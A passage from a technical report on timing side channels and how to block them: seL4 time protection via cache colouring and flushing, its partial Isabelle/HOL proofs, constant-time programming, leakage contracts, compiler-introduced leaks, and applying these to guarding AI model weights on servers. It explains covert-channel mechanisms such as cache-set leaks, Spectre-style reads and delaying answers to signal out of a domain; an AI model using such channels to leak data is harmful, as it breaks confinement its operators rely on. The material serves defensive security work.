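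Shared memory was harder to protect. The design that worked gives each domain its own buffer in its own colour. During the switch, the kernel or a trusted program copies the writer's buffer into the reader's and pads the operation to its worst-case duration. The reader never touches the writer's copy, so its reads have no effect that the writer can time. Sison puts the overhead at about 19–34% per page. A short text query fits in a page, so this overhead might be acceptable for queries to a model server, but it would be a serious burden for larger transfers.

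The two domains could avoid copying by sharing one buffer in a colour that neither uses for anything else. This would use up one of the few colours available. Typical Arm boards have 16, according to Sison, and Sethu's Cheshire has four. The kernel would also have to put the buffer's part of the cache into a known state at every switch. Cheshire has no command for flushing only that part when colouring is used, so Sethu tried reading the whole buffer into the cache instead, the method that Buckley and colleagues had criticised.

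It still leaked. Each page of the buffer contributes one line to every set of its colour, and each set on Cheshire has eight slots. If the buffer has more than eight pages, its lines do not all fit, and the cache replaces lines at random when a set is full. The lines that remain after the kernel reads the buffer therefore depend partly on which were there before, and a malicious reader can influence that. With a 14-page buffer, Sethu measured a leak of 118 millibits on first use, against a noise floor of 2.3. The leak shrank each time the sender used it. An earlier test with a nine-page buffer had shown no obvious leak because it combined 20,000 consecutive rounds, so the first few barely affected the result. A measurement at the noise floor can thus miss a channel that works only briefly, but long enough that it could leak part of a key.

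The researchers have since turned to hardware for this problem too. Cheshire can also use a dynamically partitionable last-level cache, which lets software create partitions of different sizes and flush them one at a time. Sethu did not use it because the existing version of time protection relies on colouring and would have needed reworking. Sison reported in September 2026 that the team was now using it for communication between domains and was adding padding to the flush, because the flush's duration could otherwise leak information. A flush command also makes a proof more practical. To verify flushing by reading data into the cache, researchers would need an accurate model of how each cache replaces its lines, which manufacturers are unlikely to provide.

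### One domain at a time

Even complete time protection, as these researchers have built it, would not cover hardware that several domains use at the same time. Programs on different cores share the connections to memory, and a sender can signal by varying how much bandwidth it uses. Colouring does not prevent this, because the programs are competing for bandwidth, not cache space. Ge and colleagues placed this channel outside the scope of their work and thought it was probably impossible to close on the hardware of the time. Intel had introduced a feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but it enforces the limits too imprecisely to stop a covert channel.

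To confine a malicious program, they therefore require the system to use a single core or to schedule all its cores together, so that only one domain runs at a time. Buckley and colleagues assume a single core because the verification of seL4 for multiple cores is unfinished. They also exclude state outside the processor chip, such as that of memory controllers, for which other researchers have proposed separate defences.

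Running one customer at a time would cost too much in cloud computing, so Ge and colleagues let different customers' virtual machines run at the same time on separate cores. In this setting they try to prevent only side channels, because a malicious program in a virtual machine with a network connection can leak secrets without using a hardware channel. They also considered side channels through the memory bus probably infeasible, since researchers had demonstrated one only in a simulator. They made that judgement about ordinary processors and did not test it on accelerators.

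A server for a large model fits these limits badly. Scheduling all its cores together would keep other domains off all of them while the domain with the weights was running. Its GPUs can also keep working while the processor switches domains, and fence.t resets only the processor core that executes it. Devices can create timing channels even on a small machine such as Cheshire, where Sethu lists contention involving the display controller among the channels that already existed.

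Time protection also does not address delays caused by a program's own calculations, which Buckley and colleagues consider the program's responsibility, not the operating system's. A customer who times a model's answers could therefore still learn something from the delays, even if nothing else were running on the server.

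## Proving time protection

The researchers behind seL4 once considered it infeasible to prove that a kernel prevents timing channels. Representing the cache as state made such a proof seem more feasible, because it makes a timing channel much like a storage channel. When Buckley and colleagues tried this for seL4, they found that they still had to reason about the order in which programs use that state, and nobody outside the manufacturer knows that order.

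Buckley and colleagues call this the unknown-trace problem. A trace is the exact sequence of reads, writes and other interactions between a program and the hardware. The source code does not determine the trace, because a compiler can rearrange memory accesses, many processors rearrange them again as the program runs, and the cache's replacement rule affects which of them go to main memory. The instruction set omits these details and timing, and they say that even a complete description of the hardware would be far too complex to reason about.

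### How refinement can break confidentiality

Refinement guarantees that seL4's C code does only what the abstract specification allows, but this is not enough for confidentiality. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number function whose specification lets any program call it and allows it to return any integer. An implementation that returns a secret integer is a correct refinement, but it reveals the secret to any program that calls it.

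The leak is possible because the specification leaves a choice open and the implementation uses a secret to make that choice. For the 2013 confidentiality theorem, the seL4 team removed every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. If the specification fixes which number the function returns, the code can't return a secret instead.

This remedy fails for timing because the specification would have to fix the order of every memory access, which the kernel's developers do not know. Buckley and colleagues therefore leave the order unspecified and prove that no order leaks information if the accesses stay within certain addresses.

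### Defining time protection

The researchers first needed to define exactly what to prove. Sison, Buckley and colleagues published a definition in 2023, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*. The definition behind the 2013 theorem was too permissive because, if one domain may send to another, it allows the recipient to learn anything the sender can observe. Once the model includes caches and a clock, the sender can observe those too, so the old definition would allow that information to leak with every message.

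Sison and colleagues illustrate the problem with a web browser that handles passwords and may reach the network only through a trusted encryption program. The browser may send data to the encryption program, but it must not be able to signal to it through the cache, because the encryption program might unwittingly pass the signal on. A model server could have the same structure, with the weights in one domain and a trusted filter that checks answers in another. The new definition allows the answer through but nothing else:

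```
for every domain u and all reachable states s and t:

if    s and t agree on the scheduler's data,
and   s and t agree on what the policy lets the running domain send to u,
and   s and t agree on everything u can observe,
then  one step later, s and t still agree on everything u can observe
```

The second condition is the main change. Suppose two sets of weights produce the same answer but leave different lines in the cache. The resulting states agree on what the policy lets the weights' domain send, so the filter must not be able to distinguish them.

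The definition also depends on what counts as a step. If the filter could count the sender's steps, it could infer how long the sender had been calculating. Sison and colleagues therefore give each observer its own version of the system, in which everything the sender does before a message to that observer counts as one step. For a third domain that receives no message, the sender's whole turn counts as one step.

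They proved this property for a generic operating system in about 7,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Their model sorts the hardware's hidden state by how the operating system can protect it:

- Flushable state is everything that the operating system resets when it switches domains, such as the L1 caches and branch predictors. The model does not distinguish between these components.
- Partitionable state is everything that the operating system can divide between domains, mainly the caches outside the core.
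- The clock holds the exact time.

The running domain can observe all the flushable state, its own part of the partitionable state and the clock. A domain waiting for its turn can observe only its own part of the partitionable state.

If the hardware state an attacker can reach contains no secrets while the attacker is running, no measurement of that state can reveal any. Researchers can therefore prove something about timing without knowing the processor's actual timings. The proof doesn't calculate how long a memory access takes or model an attacker who times one.

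### Touched addresses

To apply this approach to seL4, Buckley and colleagues had to connect it to well over a million lines of existing proof. They put the caches and the clock in a separate extension, which needed only one new thing from the kernel's specification: a touched-address set for each step, containing every address the kernel might access during that step. The set can be larger than necessary. For example, it can include a whole object when the kernel reads only part of it, or every object in a table when the kernel reads only one.

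The extension then uses a function called the trace selector to turn each set into a trace, which is a sequence of reads, writes, flushes and waits in which every address comes from the set. Buckley and colleagues do not specify which sequence the selector returns, so their proof has to hold for every such sequence.

The selector's choice may depend only on the hidden hardware state that the running domain can observe. Without this restriction, the selector could act like the faulty random-number function and order one domain's accesses according to another domain's secret.

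This approach is compatible with refinement because a more detailed version of the kernel only has to touch a subset of the predicted addresses. If the C code touches fewer addresses than predicted, the confidentiality result still applies, since it covers every trace within the predicted set. If the code touches an address outside that set, the researchers have to add the address to the specification and prove the result again.

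### An example with two domains

Suppose domain W holds a model's weights and has kernel objects at addresses 10, 11 and 12. Domain S belongs to a stranger and has objects at 20 and 21. Page colouring gives each domain its own part of the L2 cache.

W makes a system call, and the kernel looks something up in W's objects. The specification doesn't determine which objects it reads, so the touched-address set is {10, 11, 12}. The table compares two runs in which one weight differs, causing the kernel's accesses to differ too. The clock values are invented.

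| | Weight is 3 | Weight is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel's accesses for W | read 10 | read 11, write 12 |
| On-core state before the flush | holds 10 | holds 11 and 12 |
| W's part of the L2 cache | holds 10 | holds 11 and 12 |
| S's part of the L2 cache | holds 20 | holds 20 |
| Clock after the flush | 940 | 965 |
| On-core state when S starts | reset | reset |
| Clock when S starts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

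When S starts, the on-core state, S's part of the L2 cache and the clock are the same in both runs. W's part of the cache still differs, but S can't observe it. S then makes a system call with the touched-address set {20, 21}. The selector might return "read 21, read 20" or any other sequence that uses these addresses. Because its choice depends only on what S can observe, it returns the same sequence in both runs, and S's view stays the same. The same argument can be repeated for any number of turns.

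The argument can fail in two ways. Suppose W's object at 12 contains a reference to 21, and the kernel follows it. The touched-address set then includes 21, so the kernel might read 21 when the weight is 3 but not when it is −3. S could detect the difference because its first access to 21 would be faster in one run than in the other. This is a software fault that a proof about the kernel can rule out.

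In the second case, every access stays within the right domain, but the L2 cache uses a single counter, shared by all colours, to decide which line to discard next. W's accesses advance the counter by different amounts in the two runs, so S later loses different lines. This processor therefore violates the restriction on the trace selector. A proof about the kernel could not reveal this, because it assumes that the hardware keeps the domains' parts of the cache separate.

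### The main theorem

To rule out the first failure, Buckley and colleagues require the kernel to maintain what they call the partition subset invariant:

```
physical locations of the touched addresses  ⊆  the running domain's partition
```

The invariant concerns the kernel's own behaviour, and it uses physical locations because these determine where data go in the caches outside the core. Page tables confine ordinary programs to their own memory, but Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, notes that no hardware confines the kernel in the same way. Checking each memory access in software would make the kernel much slower, so a proof is the practical way to get this guarantee.

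The main theorem has the following form:

```
if    the kernel's model satisfies confidentiality,
      with touched-address sets included in what must agree,
and   every operation maintains the partition subset invariant,
and   every domain switch carries out the protection steps correctly,
then  the extended model, with caches and a clock, satisfies confidentiality
```

The first condition is slightly stronger than the property the seL4 team proved in 2013. If the set of addresses S touches depended on W's weights, the traces the selector could choose for S would also depend on the weights, and S might detect the difference.

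Isabelle/HOL has checked the theorem, but it depends on conditions that nobody in 2023 had proved seL4 fully satisfies. The theorem covers only a single core and a policy of total isolation. The generic proof by Sison and colleagues allows communication and includes a small example with one-way messages, but it isn't about the seL4 kernel.

The third condition needs particular care because the kernel's abstract specification has no caches to flush. Researchers have to mark which step is a domain switch, and the extension then simulates the flushing and padding. They expect to use refinement to settle separately whether the C code flushes the hardware at that point.

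The padding also has to last long enough. In the generic model, the next domain starts at the time

```
T0 + w0 + w1 + w2 + w3
```

where *T0* is when the timer interrupt should arrive and *w0* is the longest time for which handling another interrupt could delay it. The other terms are the longest times needed to flush the shared kernel data (*w1*), reset the on-core state (*w2*) and change domains (*w3*). If someone underestimates one of these limits, a switch could overrun, and the next domain could learn something from its late start. The proof takes the limits as given, so somebody has to establish them for the actual processor.

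### What the hardware must guarantee

The theorem needs several guarantees from the hardware:

- Software can reset all of the flushable state to a fixed value.
- Software can partition the off-core caches by colour. The time an access takes in such a cache depends only on whether the cache holds the addresses that compete for the same space.
- Software can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
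- Every flush has a known maximum duration, as does any system call or interrupt that could delay a switch.
- The duration of an on-core flush depends only on on-core state. The time needed to flush an address from an off-core cache depends only on which addresses of the same colour are in that cache.

The fence.t instruction on the CVA6 processor provides the reset and the wait. Several of the other guarantees limit what a duration may depend on. A manufacturer could offer these guarantees without publishing exact timings or a replacement rule, much as a leakage contract limits what a processor may reveal without describing its whole design. Someone would still have to check that the processor meets them.

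The generic model also assumes that each device belongs to one domain, that its interrupts arrive only during that domain's turn, and that separate devices do not communicate. The GPUs in a model server exchange data constantly, so the server would fit these assumptions only if one treated all its GPUs as a single device belonging to the weights' domain. Even then, the generic model would not describe what happens inside that device.

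Buckley and colleagues expect researchers could add other kinds of hardware state in the same way. If software can reset a component completely, the proof needs no information about how programs use it, and if software can only partition the component, the proof needs only the partition that each step uses. An accelerator's caches could therefore fit the method if the manufacturer provided one of these mechanisms. Contention for memory bandwidth would not fit so easily, because it arises when two domains run at once and the proof's model runs them in turn.

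### Why reading data does not reset a cache

The formal work also changed the kernel's design. At every switch, the kernel read its shared data into the cache. Buckley and colleagues found the flaw in this step when they examined it for verification, because they would have had to show that two caches with different contents become identical after the same reads.

This is not generally true. For example, suppose a group of two cache slots contains lines A and B in one run, and K and B in the other. The kernel reads K in both runs. In the second run K is already present, so B stays. In the first run K has to replace either A or B. If it replaces B, the next domain's access to B will be slow in the first run and fast in the second. The cache may also record which line it used last, which can affect later replacements.

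In the extension, a read therefore has an unspecified effect on the cache, and only a flush sets part of it to a fixed value. A suitable flush would also have to reset any record that affects which entries the cache later replaces. The kernel does not need such a flush if its domains share only scheduling data.

The proof work simplified other parts of the kernel. Ge and colleagues had flushed the core just before returning to the new domain. Buckley and colleagues found that the kernel could do this earlier, because everything it touches afterwards belongs to the new domain. They also removed a step that copied the kernel's stack at each switch, because the stack's contents at that point are always the same.

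### Hundreds of broken proofs

To use the theorem, the team had to show that seL4 maintains the partition subset invariant. They first planned to record the addresses touched as the kernel's model ran. Each access would add its address to a set, and the model would fail on any access outside the set. The existing refinement proofs have to show that the model never fails, so they would also show that the set was complete.

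*Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025) reports that this plan required the team to modify about 125 functions and broke well over 900 proofs. Many of these proofs relied on memory reads changing nothing, but under the plan every read also updates the touched-address set. The team estimated that the repairs would take one to two years, and at least nine months of work remained when it put the project on hold.

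In September 2026, Sison reported more than 685 proof breakages, not counting those the team had already fixed. About 245 were in proofs of the kernel's basic invariants, 94 in proofs about access control and 346 in proofs about information flow. These figures cover only the abstract specification, and Sison expected more breakages at the lower levels.

The team has since replaced the changing set with a fixed one. Each domain's cache colours determine its permanent set of addresses, and the new invariant is that no kernel object in a domain's set refers to an address outside that set. The kernel finds objects by following references, so starting from W's objects in the earlier example, it can reach 10, 11 and 12 but never 21. Reading an object doesn't change any references, so the old proofs about reads remain valid.

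The change also suits Proofcraft, which is working on verifying seL4 for multiple cores. Nair explains that this work needs similar checks on memory accesses but has to make them in the model of the C code, and that tracking addresses in the abstract specification would have interfered with it. The C model already checks pointers whenever the kernel uses them, and for time protection Liang extended those checks to require that the address lies in the running domain's partition. The remaining task is to prove, using the new invariant, that these checks always succeed.

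Nair needed three attempts to find the right invariant. The first version covered one object at a time, and the second covered every object in the current domain. The second failed when Nair reached the scheduler, because it guaranteed nothing about the domain that would run next. The final version covers all domains. Adopting it broke about a third of Nair's earlier proofs, most of which Nair then repaired.

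By November 2025, Nair had completed more than 45 proofs that individual functions maintain the invariant, some under extra conditions. These functions include two of the three that make up the kernel's main entry point. Most of the remaining work is in the third, which handles system calls, interrupts and faults.

Nair's proofs also depend on assumptions that someone will have to justify. They assume a function that assigns addresses to domains without overlap, because the specification does not include cache colours. Like the 2013 theorem, they also assume that the system is correctly set up when it starts. The invariant is false during startup, because the first program has to hand out memory to every domain.

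Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (June 2026) named refinement as the next step. The table shows the state of the work as of September.

| Part of the proof | Status |
|---|---|
| Definition and proof for a generic operating system | Finished in 2023 |
| Theorem that adds caches and a clock to a kernel's model | Finished in 2023, but conditional |
| Connecting seL4's abstract specification to that theorem | Done except for the new invariant |
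| Proof of the invariant for the whole abstract specification | In progress |
| Extending the result to the C code | Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel |
| Proof for domains that may communicate | Planned, using the 2023 definition |

There is thus still no complete proof of time protection for seL4, even for one core and domains that never communicate.

Automation has already reduced some of the labour. Nair used crunch, a tool that dates from 2008, to shorten the proofs for 14 functions to one line each, which saved a couple of weeks. AI could plausibly do much more, because many of the remaining proofs follow a pattern that Nair describes as manageable but tedious, and Isabelle rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. However, in September Sison described the progress as building on the two theses and didn't credit any of it to AI. People would still have to check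 the assumptions, because Isabelle cannot check whether the assumed division of addresses matches a real machine, and it will accept a proof of any statement if two assumptions contradict each other.

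## Constant-time programs and leakage contracts

Time protection does not deal with delays that come from a program's own calculations. Programmers of encryption software have worked on such delays since 1996, when Paul Kocher described timing attacks against it. They write constant-time programs, which keep secrets from affecting how long the program takes. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Let’s DOIT*, give the three rules that these programs typically follow:

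1. Never branch on a condition that depends on a secret.
2. Never access memory at an address that depends on a secret.
3. Never use a secret as an operand of an instruction whose duration varies with its operands.

Despite the name, a constant-time program may take longer to encrypt a longer message, because the length is usually public.

### The leakage trace

To check the rules, we can record the direction of every branch, the address of every memory access and the operands of every variable-time instruction. This record is the program's leakage trace. Consider a program that uses a secret *w* to choose between two tables and a public number *x* to choose an entry:

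```
if w > 0:
    r = A[x]
else:
    r = B[x]
```

If *x* is 4 and *w* is 3, the trace is "condition true, read A[4]". If *w* is −3, it is "condition false, read B[4]". The traces differ, so the program breaks the first two rules. A constant-time version reads both entries and uses a mask to keep one of them:

```
a = A[x]
b = B[x]
m = all ones if w > 0, otherwise all zeros   (calculated without a branch)
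r = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)
```

The trace is now "read A[4], read B[4]" for every *w*. But it doesn't include timing, so equal traces guarantee equal timing only if the processor's timing depends on no secrets beyond what the trace reveals. A leakage contract states this assumption precisely.

### Contracts and how they combine

Reineke defines a leakage contract as a function that takes the machine's state, as the instruction set describes it, and returns the information the next instruction may leak. The function is made up of atoms, each with a condition, such as "the next instruction is a division", and a rule for what leaks when the condition is true, such as "the divisor". Applying the contract at every instruction of a run produces a trace. The three constant-time rules correspond to a contract whose atoms expose branches, addresses and the operands of variable-time instructions.

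Write *trace(s)* for the contract's trace of a run that starts in state *s*, and *view(s)* for what an attacker sees of the hardware, cycle by cycle, during the same run. Reineke's two main definitions are then:

```
The processor satisfies the contract:
    for all s, s′ with the same microarchitectural state,
    if trace(s) = trace(s′), then view(s) = view(s′)

Program P satisfies noninterference under the contract:
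    for all s, s′ that start P and differ only in private data,
    trace(s) = trace(s′)
```

If both are true, the program is secure against the hardware-level attacker. The program produces the same trace from any two starting states that differ only in private data, so the processor gives the attacker the same view of the two runs. The runs must also start with the same cache contents and other microarchitectural state. Reineke includes this condition only in the definition of contract satisfaction, but the conclusion needs it too, because a difference in the initial cache contents can affect timing by itself.

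This result lets a programmer prove the second property without knowing how the processor's caches work. The manufacturer can later redesign the caches without invalidating that proof, as long as the new processor still satisfies the contract.

### A division that sometimes finishes early

Reineke's example is a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The attacker sees the cycle in which each instruction finishes. The table shows the trace under each of three contracts for a program that only divides register R1 by register R2, with R1 set to 0.

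| Divisor (R2) | Cycles | Contract exposes the divisor | Contract exposes the dividend | Contract exposes whether the divisor is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 42 | 32 | 42 | 0 | no |
| 7 | 32 | 7 | 0 | no |

The processor satisfies the contract that exposes the divisor, because two divisions can take different times only if their divisors differ. It violates the contract that exposes the dividend, because divisors of 0 and 42 give the same trace under that contract, but one division takes one cycle and the other takes 32. A programmer who relied on the second contract could divide by a secret, prove the program secure and still leak whether the secret was 0 or 1.

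The processor also satisfies the last contract, which describes its leak more exactly. That contract allows a program to divide by a secret that is always at least 2. The contract that exposes the whole divisor forbids this, although it is safe on this processor. But the more exact contract leaves the manufacturer less freedom. A later processor that also finished early for a divisor of 2 would violate it but still satisfy the contract that exposes the whole divisor.

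### Running two copies side by side

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, but most verification tools check one run at a time. Reineke describes a tool, ct-verif, that combines two copies of a program into one. Both copies receive the same public input, but their secrets may differ. The copies must take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, and an automatic solver searches for secrets that make them differ.

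In the first table program, the copies must agree on whether *w* is greater than 0, and the solver can disprove this with the secrets 3 and −3. In the masked version, the copies only have to read the same entries of A and B, which they always do because they share *x*. A successful proof covers every possible pair of secrets, not just the pairs somebody tested.

Jasmin, a programming language for cryptography, uses a simpler check. The programmer labels each input as public or secret, and anything computed from a secret is also treated as secret. The checker rejects any program that uses a secret value as a branch condition or memory address. This rules out some safe programs, such as one that branches on *w* − *w*, which is always zero. A two-copy check could accept that program.

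### How compilers undo the property

Programmers usually check source code or an intermediate form of the program, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) found that compilation can bring back leaks that programmers had removed. One example is a function in HACL\*, a cryptographic library with formally verified source code. Like the constant-time program above, the function uses a mask to choose between two values. The compiler LLVM recognised the masking as a choice, replaced it with a general "select" operation, and then selected efficient instructions for that operation on each type of processor. Some versions used branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86. On 32-bit Arm, some versions read from an address chosen using the secret.

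The compiler was still correct in the usual sense, because the function returned the right value. ct-verif checks LLVM's intermediate code, where "select" is not a branch, so a tool like it could miss a branch that the compiler adds later.

To find out how common the problem was, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with 23 versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM for six types of processor. They ran the binaries in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the traces. Of 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch that the researchers attributed to the compiler, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one such memory access. The most common desktop and server processors, 64-bit x86 and 64-bit Arm, had fewer leaks than MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86. Turning off optimisation reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them. The study did not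 assess how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit, and it may have missed some because it compared only eight runs in each test.

One remedy is to let programmers tell the compiler which choices are sensitive. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a new LLVM operation that selects between two values and that the optimiser must not turn into a branch. The operation becomes a single conditional instruction on 64-bit x86 and 64-bit Arm. Alexandre (2026), in *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64 (PR #166706)* shows that its developers were still revising it in May 2026.

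Another remedy is to prove that the compiler preserves the constant-time property, meaning that if a source program's trace is independent of secrets, so is the compiled program's. *Formalization of security* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of this for the Jasmin compiler and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Such proofs are easier for Jasmin because its programmers control which machine instructions the compiler uses. In C, as Arranz-Olmos and colleagues point out, even `x / 16` is ambiguous, because the compiler may produce either a bit shift or a division, whose timing could vary.

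Compilers can also repair existing code. In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) modified the CompCert compiler to replace secret-dependent branches with code that calculates both outcomes and keeps one. They tested it on an electronic door opener with a RISC-V processor and AES encryption code that was not constant-time. One function in that code returned early if a secret-dependent value was zero. The repair cut the standard deviation of decryption times from 78.8 cycles to 19.3.

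The repaired program still broke the other two rules. In a simple processor model without caches, decryption always took about 200,000 cycles, compared with 64,000 to 106,000 before the repair. When Ganz and colleagues added a data cache to the model, the estimate ranged from 452,000 to 556,000 cycles, and variable-time multiplication also caused differences. Statistical tests on the real processor suggested that some secret-dependent cache effects remained, because the program still used secrets to look up table entries. To remove these effects, the researchers made each lookup read every cache line of the table.

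### What verified libraries achieve

Libjade is a cryptographic library written in Jasmin. The version that Arranz-Olmos and colleagues examined has 44 implementations of encryption and related functions. All of them keep secrets out of branch conditions and memory addresses, even when the processor executes instructions speculatively. They also avoid arithmetic instructions known to leak.

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues then tested a stricter version of the third rule, which allows a program to use secrets only in instructions on Intel's published list. Intel guarantees that the timing of these instructions doesn't depend on their data, including on future processors. Nineteen implementations already complied, and the researchers changed the other 25. Much of the work involved rotation, which shifts a number's bits and moves those that fall off one end to the other. Intel's list omits the rotation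 instructions, so the researchers replaced them with shifts and other simple operations.

The table shows what the changes cost on an Intel 11700K processor, in cycles for 16 KiB of data.

| Function | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 encryption | 97,222 | 161,288 | 66% |
| SHA-256 hashing | 247,110 | 342,762 | 39% |
| SHA3-256 hashing | 138,626 | 182,626 | 32% |
| Poly1305 authentication, with vector instructions | 8,968 | 9,002 | 0.4% |

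The first three are general-purpose versions. Programs that use vector instructions to process several numbers at once often needed no changes or could be changed with little overhead.

Libjade's guarantees still depend on Intel's processors behaving as Intel describes. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) removed this kind of assumption for one small system. They proved both halves of the composition result for a simple processor they designed and a program that uses the Salsa20 cipher, then combined the two proofs into one machine-checked theorem. Commercial processors are much more complex, and checking whether they satisfy a contract is a separate problem, covered in the next section.

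### Where the leakage model has been wrong

Processors have repeatedly leaked information that leakage contracts omit. When this happens, a proof under the contract remains valid but no longer guarantees that the secret is protected.

HACL\* assumes that multiplying integers takes the same time whatever their values, but Lau and colleagues note that this is false on some Arm and 32-bit x86 processors. Division caused a more serious failure in the reference implementation of Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues describe an attack called KyberSlash, in which researchers recovered a private key by timing a division whose dividend depended on a secret. In Reineke's example, only the divisor affected the timing, so a contract that treats only the divisor as leaked would hold on that processor but fail on those vulnerable to KyberSlash.

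Speculative execution caused a more general failure. The Spectre attack, in which a processor reads from an array before it has finished checking the index, showed that many processors didn't satisfy the contract on which constant-time programs relied. The following program can leak in this way:

```
if x < size of A:
    y = A[x]
    z = B[y]
```

Suppose *x* is too large and the data beyond the end of A are secret. The ordinary leakage trace contains neither read, so it reveals no secret. But if the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it performs both reads, and the address of the second depends on the secret value the first fetched.

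Researchers responded by extending the contract to include the instructions a processor might execute after a wrong guess. The trace then contains the address of the second read, so a checker rejects the program. Jasmin supports a repair in which the program records whether the processor has guessed wrongly, calculating this without branches, and uses the record to mask values before they can leak. The check assumes an attacker who fully controls the processor's guesses about branches and about where functions return. It relies on the operating system to block another variant of Spectre, in which the processor reads data before an earlier write has finished.

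Data-dependent prefetchers can also break the second rule. An ordinary prefetcher predicts which data a program will need from the addresses the program has already used. A data-dependent one also uses the values in memory. For example, it may find a value that could be an address and fetch from that address. It could therefore use a secret as an address and leave a trace in the cache, even if the program handles the secret only as data. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues report that Intel has such a prefetcher and disables it in a special timing mode.

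Even a program that always takes the same number of cycles can leak if the data it processes affect the processor's power use, which in turn affects the length of each cycle.

### Timing guarantees from manufacturers

Programmers long had to guess from documentation or measurements which instructions were safe to use with secrets, and those guesses could be wrong on a new processor. Intel, Arm and RISC-V now publish lists of instructions with data-independent timing, though their guarantees differ in important details.

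Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) guarantees that when a processor is in "data operand independent timing" (DOIT) mode, a listed instruction's data do not affect how many cycles it takes or the timing of other instructions. Memory addresses and constants written into the instruction can still affect timing. The guarantee also excludes power and clock frequency, and Intel warns that parts of the chip outside the core may behave differently depending on the data. Software still needs its own protection against speculative leaks.

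Even in DOIT mode, certain vector instructions can take up to one cycle longer for some data values on many Intel Core and Xeon processors from the Skylake generation onwards. Programs can avoid this by changing a setting in the processor's floating-point control register.

Arm has a similar mode, data-independent timing (DIT). When it is off, Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2026) "makes no statement about the timing properties of any instructions". When it is on, the timing of listed instructions must not depend on the data they process. However, Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found that Arm had removed instructions from the list in at least six revisions between December 2021 and December 2024. A program that complied with an older list might therefore not be safe on a later processor. Intel had not removed any instructions from its list since publishing it.

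Both modes are off by default. *Constant-time instructions and processor optimizations* (Corbet, 2023) describes a dispute among Linux developers over whether to turn them on. The developers enabled Arm's mode inside the kernel and left other programs to turn it on themselves, which is easy on Arm. On Intel processors, only the operating system can change the setting. Eric Biggers wanted Intel's mode on by default because cryptography depends on it. Dave Hansen objected that it would slow down everything else and help only carefully written code. Intel recommends the mode only for such code. The developers of the Go programming language likewise warn in their documentation that turning on Arm's mode doesn't make a variable-time program constant-time.

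RISC-V's guarantee, Zkt, needs no special mode. A manufacturer that claims to support it must make the timing of the listed instructions independent of their data at all times. According to RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024), the list includes integer multiplication but not division, and the guarantee does not cover speculative leaks such as Spectre. The list also omits floating-point arithmetic because, RISC-V says, standard cryptography makes limited use of it.

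Reineke concludes that it is not enough to treat these lists as leakage contracts whose atoms expose the operands of every unlisted instruction, because the manufacturers do not rule out timing differences from speculative execution. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which contracts the three guarantees correspond to.

### Applying the rules to model weights

AI models usually store their weights as floating-point numbers or in more compact formats, so the gap in RISC-V's list matters more for them than for encryption keys. *Towards Verified, Constant-time Floating Point Operations* (Andrysco, Nötzli and colleagues) reports that some floating-point instructions can take up to a hundred times as long for some operands as for others. *Manifest for RISC-V Constant Time Floating-Point Operations* (FPRox, June 2026) proposed an extension that would add a timing guarantee for floating-point instructions,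 but this was a personal suggestion that RISC-V's working groups had not endorsed. The Intel, Arm and RISC-V guarantees cover the processor's own instructions, not those of an attached GPU.

The first two rules are easier to follow in some parts of a model than in others. An ordinary matrix multiplication can read all the weights in a fixed order, without branching on their values. A model like Kimi K3 breaks the second rule when it chooses its experts. Ganz and colleagues' remedy for table lookups would require it to read all 896 experts for every token, 56 times as many as it uses. Alternatively, the policy could permit the release of the choice of experts, but then someone would have to show that this does not reveal too much about the weights. The length of the answer also depends on the weights, so the policy would have to permit its release too.

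Protecting the encryption key for the stored weights is much more practical, because the code that uses the key is small and verified libraries already exist. Protecting the key is also worthwhile, because anyone who obtains both it and the encrypted file has the whole model.

### Cooperating and hostile programs

Constant-time programming protects a secret only if every program with access to the secret follows the rules. A malicious component inside the domain that holds the weights can deliberately branch on a weight or use one to choose an address. A checker could detect this, but someone would have to run it on all the software in the domain. Reineke also discusses sandboxing, which aims to keep untrusted code away from secrets outside its own memory. Sandboxing does not help here, because the malicious component is already allowed to read the weights.

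Time protection is designed for such a component, because a reset like Wistoff and colleagues' fence.t instruction works whether or not the program is written to prevent leaks.

The time protection that researchers have built for seL4 requires domains to take turns, but constant-time code can protect a secret while an attacker's program runs on a neighbouring core, provided the leakage contract covers what that program can observe. Constant-time code can also protect against a customer who times the server's answers.

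Even together, the two methods don't stop a malicious component in the weights' domain from delaying an answer to send a message, which the customer who receives the answer could read from the delay. The component doesn't follow the constant-time rules, and resetting the core doesn't change when the answer leaves the server. To close this channel, a trusted program outside the domain would have to release answers at times that don't depend on the weights.

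## Proving or testing that hardware keeps its contract

To prove that a processor satisfies a leakage contract, researchers must show that any two runs with the same initial microarchitectural state and equal contract traces look the same to the attacker in every clock cycle. The proof must cover all programs and data, and runs of any length.

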